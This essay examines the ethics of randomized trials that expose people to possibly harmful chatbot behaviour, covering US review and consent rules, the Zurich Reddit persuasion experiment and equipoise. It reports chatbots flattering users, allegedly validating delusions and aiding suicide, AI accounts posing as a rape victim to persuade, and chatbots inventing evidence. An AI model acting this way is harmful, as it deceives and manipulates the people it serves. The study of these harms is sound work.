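# Research ethics for field trials that expose people to potentially harmful AI behavior

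## What counts as a trial of harmful chatbot behavior

Many people now use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as confidants and advisers as well as tools for work. Some chatbot behaviors may harm users, such as flattering them and agreeing with whatever they believe (which researchers call sycophancy), professing affection, or manipulating them into a choice. To find out whether a behavior does harm, researchers have to randomly assign some people to encounter it and others not to. Such an experiment is a field trial if it takes place in or close to the conditions in which people ordinarily use chatbots, such as at home over several weeks.

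The ethical problem is that investigators who suspect something is harmful have to give it to people to find out. *The Belmont Report*, a US national commission's 1979 statement of the principles behind American research ethics, accepted this as unavoidable: "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful."

### Alleged harms and measured harms

The most serious harms on record are allegations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) lists three cases from 2025. In April, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a note. The same month, a 25-year-old man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder provoked a fatal confrontation with police after ChatGPT had told him he should be angry. In August, a 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother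 and himself. In conversations he had posted online, the chatbot appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawsuits over the deaths of young users among the concerns behind its trial.

More reviews of such cases are appearing, though they differ in what they count as a case. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reported on one that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, has a numbered table of cases, but two of the entries are a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students and a conceptual article about adolescents. None of this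 establishes that a chatbot caused a death or a delusion that would not otherwise have occurred, but it does give a reason to investigate.

The harms that researchers have measured in randomized experiments are much milder. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. In a shorter live-chat experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about half a point less likely to repair a conflict and about a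 point more confident that they had been right. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship increased attachment to it, with no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

Users may not notice anything wrong. People in the live-chat experiment rated the sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to come back. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that chose between versions by user preference would have chosen the sycophantic one.

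Trials of this size can measure a change of a fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale, but they are too small to measure rare, severe harms such as death. Suppose a behavior triggered a psychiatric crisis in one user out of 10,000 over a few weeks. In a trial that exposed 1,000 people to it, the expected number of crises would be 0.1, so there would most likely be none. Investigators therefore measure possible early signs of harm. Morrin suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider counterevidence and how strong their urge to continue is, then tracking their sleep and behavior. Researchers do not yet know how well these measures predict the rare, severe harms.

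### Why someone has to randomize

Researchers have other sources of evidence, most of which expose nobody to anything new. SPIRALS, a research project involving Stanford and three other universities, invites people to report harmful experiences with chatbots and donate their transcripts. The transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote and how a conversation developed, but not what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, and they come from people who already believe they were harmed. Morrin also objects that two people can write much the same words in very different mental states, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least.

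Surveys reach many more people, including those who came to no harm. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Heavy use may make people depressed, depressed people may turn to chatbots because they are awake at night with nobody to talk to, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both.

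A little notation helps here. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, write the quantity that an experiment is after as E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the exposure, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and E means the average over everyone. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. What a survey provides is the difference between users and non-users, which has two parts:

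*observed difference = effect of use on the users + difference that would have existed anyway*

The second part is the problem, and researchers can't tell how large it is from a survey of users and non-users alone. Statisticians can adjust for age, income and whatever else the survey covered, but not for what it left out. Random assignment removes the second part on average, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's mood, job or loneliness. Chance imbalances remain, but they tend to shrink as the trial grows.

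Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the investigators randomize. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different conversation topics, for 28 days. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so that finding is correlational, like a survey result, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, but because every participant had a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbots or the season caused the decline.

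Researchers can avoid exposing people to harm by experimenting on simulated users, but the results may be biased. A language model can play thousands of users with a given age, sex and background, and researchers can expose them to anything. Lin and colleagues argue that such an experiment is actually an observational study, because the treatment can change who the simulated user is. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks with one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may fill in the missing details of the man's life as those of a serious athlete, whereas a coach who speaks in general terms may lead it to make him less active. The two groups then contain different people despite starting from the same description, so random assignment no longer makes them comparable. Lin and colleagues tested for this drift by asking simulated users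 about traits that no conversation could change, such as race, and checking whether the answers differed between groups. They found evidence of it in several major families of models. Specifying more of the relevant traits at the start reduced the bias but did not guarantee its removal.

Simulated users also compare poorly with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios, with or without a chatbot's help. When they repeated the exercise with simulated patients, the chatbots did better than they had with people,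 and the simulated results correlated only weakly with the human ones. Simulation may still be useful for screening out the worst behavior before anyone is exposed to it, but it is a poor substitute for studying real people when the question is whether they come to harm.

### Four kinds of trial

Experiments with chatbots raise different ethical problems depending on what the investigators expect to happen and what the participants know. They fall roughly into four kinds:

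- A comparison of two plausible products, either of which a company might sell. Fang and colleagues' comparison of text and voice is an example.
- Deliberate exposure to a behavior that the investigators think may be harmful, as when Kirk and colleagues gave people a chatbot built to seek a relationship with them.
- A test of a treatment that may misfire, such as the mental health chatbot for students in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*.
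- An undisclosed experiment in a live community, such as the one in which University of Zurich researchers posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum without telling its members, a case that Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*.

The borders are not sharp. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial looks like a product comparison because their sycophantic chatbot resembles products that people already use. It also exposed people to a suspected harm, since the team knew of earlier experiments in which a single sycophantic conversation had distorted people's judgment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is similarly hard to place. It assigned people to three weeks with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to an activity without AI, and tested whether Replika would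 harm or help their social lives. A company's A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product on its own users, may both compare plausible products and be undisclosed.

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people identify medical conditions, using invented scenarios that put participants at little risk. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition than people with one. That result would be alarming in a clinic, but nobody in the study went without treatment because of it. Invented scenarios work for medical advice because people can reason about someone else's symptoms. They seem less useful for studying attachment to chatbots, since it is hard to see how participants could form an attachment on behalf of an invented character.

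### The basic terms of research ethics

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. According to Sen and colleagues, the committee checks that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the consent materials explain the study in a way anyone can understand. AI researchers have been slow to adopt these practices, or at least to report them. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, about 26% reported independent ethical review and about 18% reported consent. Some of the others may have had both without reporting them.

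Three principles from the Belmont Report guide these committees. Respect for persons means letting people make an informed decision about whether to take part, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means doing no harm, while maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The principles can conflict. Excluding people with a history of psychosis from a trial of sycophancy protects them, but the trial then provides no evidence about the users clinicians worry about most.

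How much scrutiny a study needs depends largely on whether it involves more than minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with people (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017), risk is minimal if the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is hard to apply to chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. An investigator could argue that an hour with a flattering chatbot is now part of daily life, but that reading would make a harmful product easier to test on people as it became more popular, which can hardly be the rule's purpose.

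An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a participant during a trial, whether or not the trial caused it. If someone in a chatbot study has a panic attack after a bereavement, that is an adverse event even before anyone has determined the cause. The Common Rule does not define the term, but *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), defines it as a "medical occurrence" and includes psychological harm. That wording fits a panic attack better than a slow loss of interest in one's friends. OHRP's separate category of unanticipated problems can include social and economic harm if the harm is unexpected, possibly related to the research, and a sign of greater risk than anyone had recognized.

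### How a chatbot differs from a drug

Much of this vocabulary comes from medicine, but a chatbot differs from a pill in that its output is not fixed in advance. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one of them to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Investigators can assign participants to a chatbot that tends to behave in a certain way, but they have to check afterward how it actually behaved with each participant. Ibrahim and colleagues did so by measuring sycophantic behavior in the chatbots' responses and asking participants how the chatbot had treated them.

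A chatbot's supplier can also change it in the middle of a trial. Morrin describes a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, in which the August version of its GPT-5 model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well as they grew longer, while the October version performed more consistently. A trial that used whichever version the company was serving between those months might have tested two treatments as if they were one. The change may also upset participants. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how users respond when a companion system they rely on is altered or interrupted. Investigators can avoid unplanned changes by running their own copy of a model. Kirk and colleagues used a modified version of Llama, which anyone can download, though such a model may behave differently from the products most people use.

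Finally, participants can use a similar chatbot at home. Nearly half of the people in Fang and colleagues' trial had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Outside use tends to hide harm. If a behavior lowers a well-being score by 0.3 points, and a third of the comparison group gets the same exposure from their own chatbots, the trial will on average show a difference of only 0.2 points. Outside use also limits what the investigators can do for someone who is struggling. In a drug trial they can take the pills away, but a participant who leaves a chatbot trial for safety reasons can still open a similar product on the same phone.

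## Which experiments need ethics review and consent

In the United States, whether a chatbot trial needs ethics review depends more on who runs it, who pays for it and what they want to learn than on how risky it is. A university team with a federal grant may need an ethics committee's approval before 50 people can talk with a flattering chatbot for an hour, but a company can usually make the same chatbot more flattering for a million customers without outside approval.

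### When the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." It doesn't define generalizable knowledge, but the phrase roughly means conclusions that hold beyond the case studied.

Because the definition of research depends on purpose, the same experiment can be research in one setting and not in another. Suppose a company gives half of its users a more agreeable chatbot. The company can argue that this is a business decision if it only wants to know which version to ship. That argument is much weaker if its scientists want to learn whether agreeable chatbots make people lonelier and plan to publish the answer. Users get the same chatbot in both cases, but the experiment that would be more useful to the public is more likely to count as research.

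The definition of research excludes some systematic work, such as journalism and public health surveillance. According to the eCFR, surveillance includes a health authority's monitoring of injuries from consumer products. A health department could therefore collect reports of psychiatric crises among chatbot users without the work counting as research, but the exclusion is unlikely to cover randomly assigning people to chatbots.

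The research must also involve human subjects, meaning living people whom an investigator obtains information about, for example by interacting with them. Changing someone's environment for research purposes counts as an intervention, so changing how a chatbot replies to someone seems to qualify. People who post on a forum are also subjects if investigators reply to them to study their reactions.

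The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities choose to apply it, or something close to it, to all their research on people regardless of funding. A company that pays for its own research doesn't have to follow the rule unless some other law applies. That may partly explain why McKee found that only about a quarter of AI conference papers with data from people reported independent review.

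The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on review and consent, which apply regardless of who pays for the research. They cover clinical investigations of products the agency regulates, including medical devices. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, so a trial of a chatbot meant to treat depression may need review even if a company funds it entirely. A chatbot sold for companionship or general wellness will often fall outside the FDA's rules. Companies therefore have some control over which rules apply to them, because they decide how to describe their product's purpose.

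### The exemption for benign behavioral interventions

Research can fall under the Common Rule and still be exempt from most of it. The exemption that matters most for chatbot trials is for "benign behavioral interventions." A study qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Every participant is an adult.
- Participants agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of data.
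- The investigators collect data only through spoken or written responses, including typed ones, or through audiovisual recording.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive.
- It is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact on participants.
- The investigators have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- If the investigators deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the research, the participants have agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. This is authorized deception.
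- The data do not readily identify anyone, or their disclosure would not put participants at legal risk or damage their finances, prospects or reputation, or a committee has done a limited review of the privacy protections.

The regulation's examples are mild, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles under various noise conditions. It sets no time limit for "brief", but a federal advisory committee interprets the word in recommendations on the website of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS (2017)). The committee says the intervention should last between a few minutes and a few hours on a single day, although investigators can collect data for longer. The recommendations include worked examples, but they do not bind ethics committees.

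In one of these examples, nursing home patients agree to have music played in their rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considered the music benign but two weeks too long, so the study would not be exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app, where a member of the research team poses as a prospective date and rejects them. The exposure is short and the students know that the investigators are withholding something, but the committee still would not exempt the study because many students would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, possibly again when they learned the truth.

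By this reading, a single short conversation with a mildly agreeable chatbot would probably qualify, but a trial like Kirk and colleagues' would not, because it gave people a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks.

The regulation does not specify who decides that a study is exempt. Institutions usually leave the decision to staff in their ethics office or to an outside review board, so someone other than the investigators has often looked at the study. But an exempt study doesn't have to meet the criteria for full approval, which include an adequate plan, where appropriate, for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.

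### Two exempt chatbot studies

Two studies that received an exemption help show its limits. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the research exempt. The team did not name the exemption category in its ethics statement, but it was probably benign behavioral interventions.

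The study met most of the conditions. The participants were adults who consented and typed their answers, and the conversations typically took five to ten minutes. The consent statement warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and everyone knew they were talking with an AI.

The "harmless" condition is the difficult one, because some of the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence and did persuade people. The committee could reason that any false belief would last only minutes, because a chatbot then corrected the false claims in a second conversation. Earlier evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories made it reasonable to expect the correction to work, and it did, but nobody could be sure of that when the first study began.

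Participants also had to confirm that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims, which might embarrass someone who had just become certain that the government was spraying chemicals from airplanes. The exemption still seems defensible to me under the regulation's wording, mostly because the exposure was short and the correction came before anyone left.

The second case is harder to defend. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot. WCG, a commercial review board, exempted the parent trial in December 2025, explicitly as a benign behavioral intervention. When the team screened participants, 13% of the first group and 20.5% of the second reported recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead.

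Participants reported those thoughts at the start, so Sona did not cause them. But an intervention that is harmless for most people may harm someone who is suicidal. The advisory committee had recommended considering the vulnerabilities of the people a study plans to recruit, and for the second group, the team deliberately recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

Duration is a clearer problem. The team followed participants for 30 days and monitored the second group's conversations with Sona for signs of danger throughout. If two weeks of background music is too long to count as brief, a month with a mental health chatbot seems too long as well. WCG may have read "brief" more loosely, as it was free to do. Clinicians did try to contact participants who showed signs of risk, but this was part of Sona's standing safety protocol, and the exemption meant that no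 committee had to judge whether that protocol was adequate for the trial.

### What a committee decides, and when it can waive consent

A study that is not exempt goes to an ethics committee. Under the Common Rule, the committee has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other connection to the institution. For some minimal-risk research, the chair or an experienced reviewer can approve a study alone, but only the full committee can reject one.

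When the committee weighs a study's risks against its benefits, the regulation tells it not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. For example, a trial on manipulation that shows which chatbot tactics work best may help people who want to use them, but the committee is not supposed to reject the trial because of that danger to people outside the study.

Investigators normally have to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, including the foreseeable risks and the right to leave at any time. In a chatbot trial, this disclosure can bias the results, because someone who has just read that a chatbot will flatter them may discount its compliments.

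A committee can therefore let investigators leave out some of the information, or waive consent entirely. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the main conditions: the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver. Under the regulation, investigators must also use identifiable data only if they need it in that form, and they should give participants more information afterward whenever appropriate.

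All of these conditions must hold, so the committee cannot waive consent under this provision for a trial that poses more than minimal risk, however much the public might learn from it. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the risks of spending an hour or a month with a manipulative chatbot are comparable to those of daily life.

An undisclosed experiment cannot use the benign-intervention exemption, because participants have to agree in advance. The advisory committee gave the example of researchers who change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film how people respond. Even this study would not be exempt under this category unless the pedestrians had agreed to take part.

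### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known undisclosed experiment with AI-written text took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta." Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how persuasive language models are when people don't know they are in a study. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the experiment.

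Their software first filtered out posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms:

- In the generic arm, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalization arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
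- In the community-aligned arm, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded the posts that were later deleted, which left 478 for analysis.

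| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization arm | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic arm | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned arm | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That comparison was not randomized. The researchers assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but took the human rate from ordinary comments on the forum. They also lost more than half of their posts to deletion. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI would look more persuasive than it was. The comparison between kinds of AI reply is more reliable, and it showed that using personal profiles made little measurable difference.

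The abstract does not mention that some of the accounts had invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the forum's moderators found that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had promised that one of them checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. Either those comments passed the check or the check was not very thorough, and either would be a reason not to leave the check to the research team.

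According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university later publicly described something weaker than approval, saying the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform participants, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

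They could do so because the committee's advice was only a recommendation, and the researchers were responsible for the study. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on diseases and on the human body, but this was a study of persuasion. The moderators also reported that the researchers had switched from the plan the committee saw, which used arguments based on people's values, to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee again.

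The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the forum was an ethical setting because people go there to ask for arguments against their views. They apologized for breaking the rules but thought the question important enough to justify it. In their abstract, they also give a scientific reason, which is that many earlier experiments used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them and who may not behave as people ordinarily do.

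That is a real limitation of studies with consent, but it does not explain why the researchers didn't approach the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. People who ask for counterarguments have not thereby agreed to let a model guess their ethnicity or pose as a rape victim when replying to them.

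Critics disagreed with the university about the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, because members might no longer trust that they were debating people. A review that looks for harm to one participant at a time can easily miss that kind of damage.

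The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. After public criticism, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the commission would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

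A US university following the Common Rule would have had more power to prevent this. Its committee's decision would have been binding, and no university official could have approved a study the committee had rejected. The researchers would also have needed approval before changing their method. The committee might still have waived consent, but it would have had to document that the study met every condition for a waiver, including minimal risk.

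### Laws that reach companies

None of this applies to a company that experiments on its own users with its own money, but other laws might. The Common Rule leaves in force any state law that gives people more protection. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the research. On its face, that includes companies. A company could still argue that its A/B tests are not research in the federal sense, or that Maryland's law does not cover an experiment run from California on users across the country.

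One stated aim of the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, a bill known as the DETOUR Act, is to promote consumer welfare in online companies' behavioral research. The bill would have barred large online operators from dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *DETOUR Act to Ban Dark Patterns on Internet*. Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns* reports that companies would also have had to disclose their experiments at least every 90 days and set up an internal review board.

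An internal board would be less independent than a university's committee, which needs at least one outside member. Even so, the bill would have stopped large companies from running behavioral experiments on users without their knowledge. *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office, announced the bill's most prominent recent version, which had two Democratic and two Republican sponsors. That version lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

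The European Union AI Act's rules on real-world testing cover only AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. Under Article 60, a company testing such a system outside a supervised "sandbox" needs a testing plan and a national authority's approval, and the test can normally last no more than six months. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent, and they must be told how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded. An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk, so a company comparing a more flattering version with a less flattering one would probably not need to follow either article.

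Under the original Act, both articles would apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The testing rules are in a different chapter from those duties, so they seem to have kept their original date.

In the United States, the agency most likely to investigate a company's experiments is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices but does not approve experiments in advance. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that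 the FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The reported demands do not concern experiments on users, but the FTC could in principle accuse a company of deception if it misled users in an experiment.

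## Equipoise and randomizing people to a chatbot that may be worse

An ethics committee that approves a randomized chatbot trial accepts that chance will decide who gets a chatbot that may be worse for them. The standard justification in research ethics is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm of the trial is better for the people in it. Ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty counts and why it matters, and the answers affect how useful equipoise is for chatbot trials.

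### Three versions of equipoise

Charles Fried, a law professor, introduced the term "equipoise" into research ethics in a 1974 book on medical experimentation. He started from a physician's duty to do what is best for each patient. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) explains that under this duty, a physician may let chance choose between two treatments only if the physician expects both to do the patient equal good. Suppose drugs A and B each have a 75% chance of helping, but A helps a little more when it works. A then has the higher expected benefit, which is the chance of helping multiplied by the size of the benefit, so the physician must prescribe A and may not enroll the patient in a trial.

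Few trials could begin under this standard, because investigators usually have some reason to think that one treatment is better. London also points out that the standard is easiest to meet when good evidence already shows that two treatments are equally effective, in which case a trial would teach doctors almost nothing.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, proposed looking at the uncertainty of the profession instead of the individual investigator. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians have no consensus about which treatment is better. Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial:

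- Clinical equipoise exists between the treatments when the trial starts.
- The design makes it reasonable to expect that a successfully completed trial will settle the dispute.

Investigators can meet both conditions while strongly preferring one treatment. Freedman imagines an ethics committee asking them whether they would want that treatment for their own families. They can answer yes and still run the trial if they recognize that competent colleagues would choose the other treatment. They may, however, have to tell participants about their preference. They cannot test a treatment that no expert supports, such as Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy.

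*The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) develops a version of equipoise for randomized trials of social programs. In one such trial, New York City took 415 households at risk of homelessness and randomly chose 208 to receive help, such as money for overdue rent. Critics said the city already knew the program worked and was wrong to deny it to the others.

MacKay argues that governments owe their residents certain outcomes, such as adequate housing, and so have a duty to use the best proven policy that respects residents' rights and that a fairly funded government could sustain. Under the principle of policy equipoise, a government may conduct or authorize a trial of such policies only if each arm is in equipoise with the best proven policy or known to be better.

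The principle also binds investigators who rely on government money or permission, but it does not directly apply to trials without government involvement. It could apply if a public health service assigned people with depression to a chatbot instead of a therapist. It probably would not apply to most trials of flattering or affectionate chatbots, even federally funded ones, because governments have no duty to provide people with chatbots that avoid such behavior.

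Philosophers also dispute whether equipoise should be used outside medicine. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, defends MacKay's version for trials in that field. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* argues that policy can have no equivalent of clinical equipoise.

### Testing the argument

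The argument from clinical equipoise has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An investigator may not assign anyone to care that experts know to be inferior.
2. If informed experts honestly disagree about which arm is better, they do not know either arm to be inferior.
3. Therefore, an investigator may assign people to either arm at random.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises show only that randomizing people does not break the rule in premise 1. A trial could still be wrong for another reason, such as a lack of consent.

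The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject premise 1. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they argued that research and therapy have fundamentally different ethics and that researchers should abandon clinical equipoise. They developed the objection in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). A good doctor has a duty to choose a treatment for the particular patient. Doctors would fail in that duty if they assigned treatments at random and avoided finding out which one a patient was taking, but a double-blind randomized trial requires both. Trials also involve scans and blood samples that don't benefit the participant. If investigators may impose the risks of these procedures to gain knowledge, Miller and Brody see no reason to hold the choice of treatment to a stricter standard.

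Miller and Brody also separate two requirements that equipoise combines. The first is that a trial needs an honest null hypothesis, meaning nobody yet knows the answer to its question. The second is that no participant should get inferior treatment. A trial that compares a new antidepressant with a placebo can meet the first requirement but not the second, because doctors may not know whether the new drug works but do know that existing drugs work better than a placebo. They would allow some such trials if the question is valuable, the design is sound, participants consent and the risks are not excessive.

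London agrees that a doctor's duty to patients is the wrong basis for research ethics. On that basis, the same trial would have to meet different standards depending on whether a physician or a psychologist ran it. London keeps a form of equipoise but bases it on the duty to treat participants as the equals of everyone else.

This version depends on a distinction between basic and personal interests. People have a basic interest in the physical and mental capacities and the freedoms they need to choose and pursue a plan of life. Their personal interests are in the particular things they want. If illness or another hazard threatens participants' basic interests, every arm must offer them care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. But investigators may ask them to give up some personal interests, so London would allow a placebo in a trial of a baldness treatment even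 though effective treatments exist.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. London also lets participants accept some risk to their basic interests for the sake of knowledge, up to roughly what society allows volunteer firefighters and paramedics to accept. Miller and Brody would presumably consider withholding effective help from a suicidal person an excessive risk. But London's position gives a committee a firmer minimum standard, because under it a trial's scientific value cannot by itself justify giving sick participants worse care than any competent expert would recommend.

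Premise 2 is harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs. Freedman could appeal to a profession with licenses and shared standards of evidence. Chatbot companionship has no comparable profession, and many of the people who know most about it work for companies that sell it. A company could keep a dispute going by paying the experts on one side. Freedman requires the disagreement to be honest but doesn't explain how a committee should check that. MacKay also notes that ethicists still dispute how much disagreement is enough.

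Experts may also lack settled opinions about a new chatbot behavior, rather than disagree about it. London counts this as equipoise too, as long as the experts do not consider the trial's arms worse than some other available option.

Finally, premise 2 may hold for people in general but fail for a particular person. Experts might disagree about whether a flattering chatbot is bad for most adults while agreeing that it is bad for someone with a history of delusions. *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (Miller and Weijer, 2003) contrasts Fried's question of whether an individual physician is uncertain with Freedman's question of whether the profession is. Miller and Weijer later argued that trials need both a committee's judgment about patients in general and a physician's judgment about each participant. London replies that investigators can apply the expert test to each participant by asking whether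 a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each arm for that person. Most chatbot trials have no physician who knows the participants, so in practice applying this test would mean screening people before randomizing them.

### When nobody owes the participant treatment

Most people in chatbot trials are not patients. Many sign up through sites such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and nobody owed them a chatbot beforehand. Premise 1 forbids inferior care, but these participants are not receiving care.

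MacKay describes one way around this, proposed by the philosopher Rebecca Kukla. Kukla argues that investigators have a duty, simply as human beings, not to keep participants from care to which they are entitled. This would rule out a trial that required people to stop seeing a therapist. MacKay objects that the argument does little for people who already cannot get the care, since the trial does not take it away from them. That is a serious gap for chatbot research, since some people may use a chatbot because they can't find or afford a therapist.

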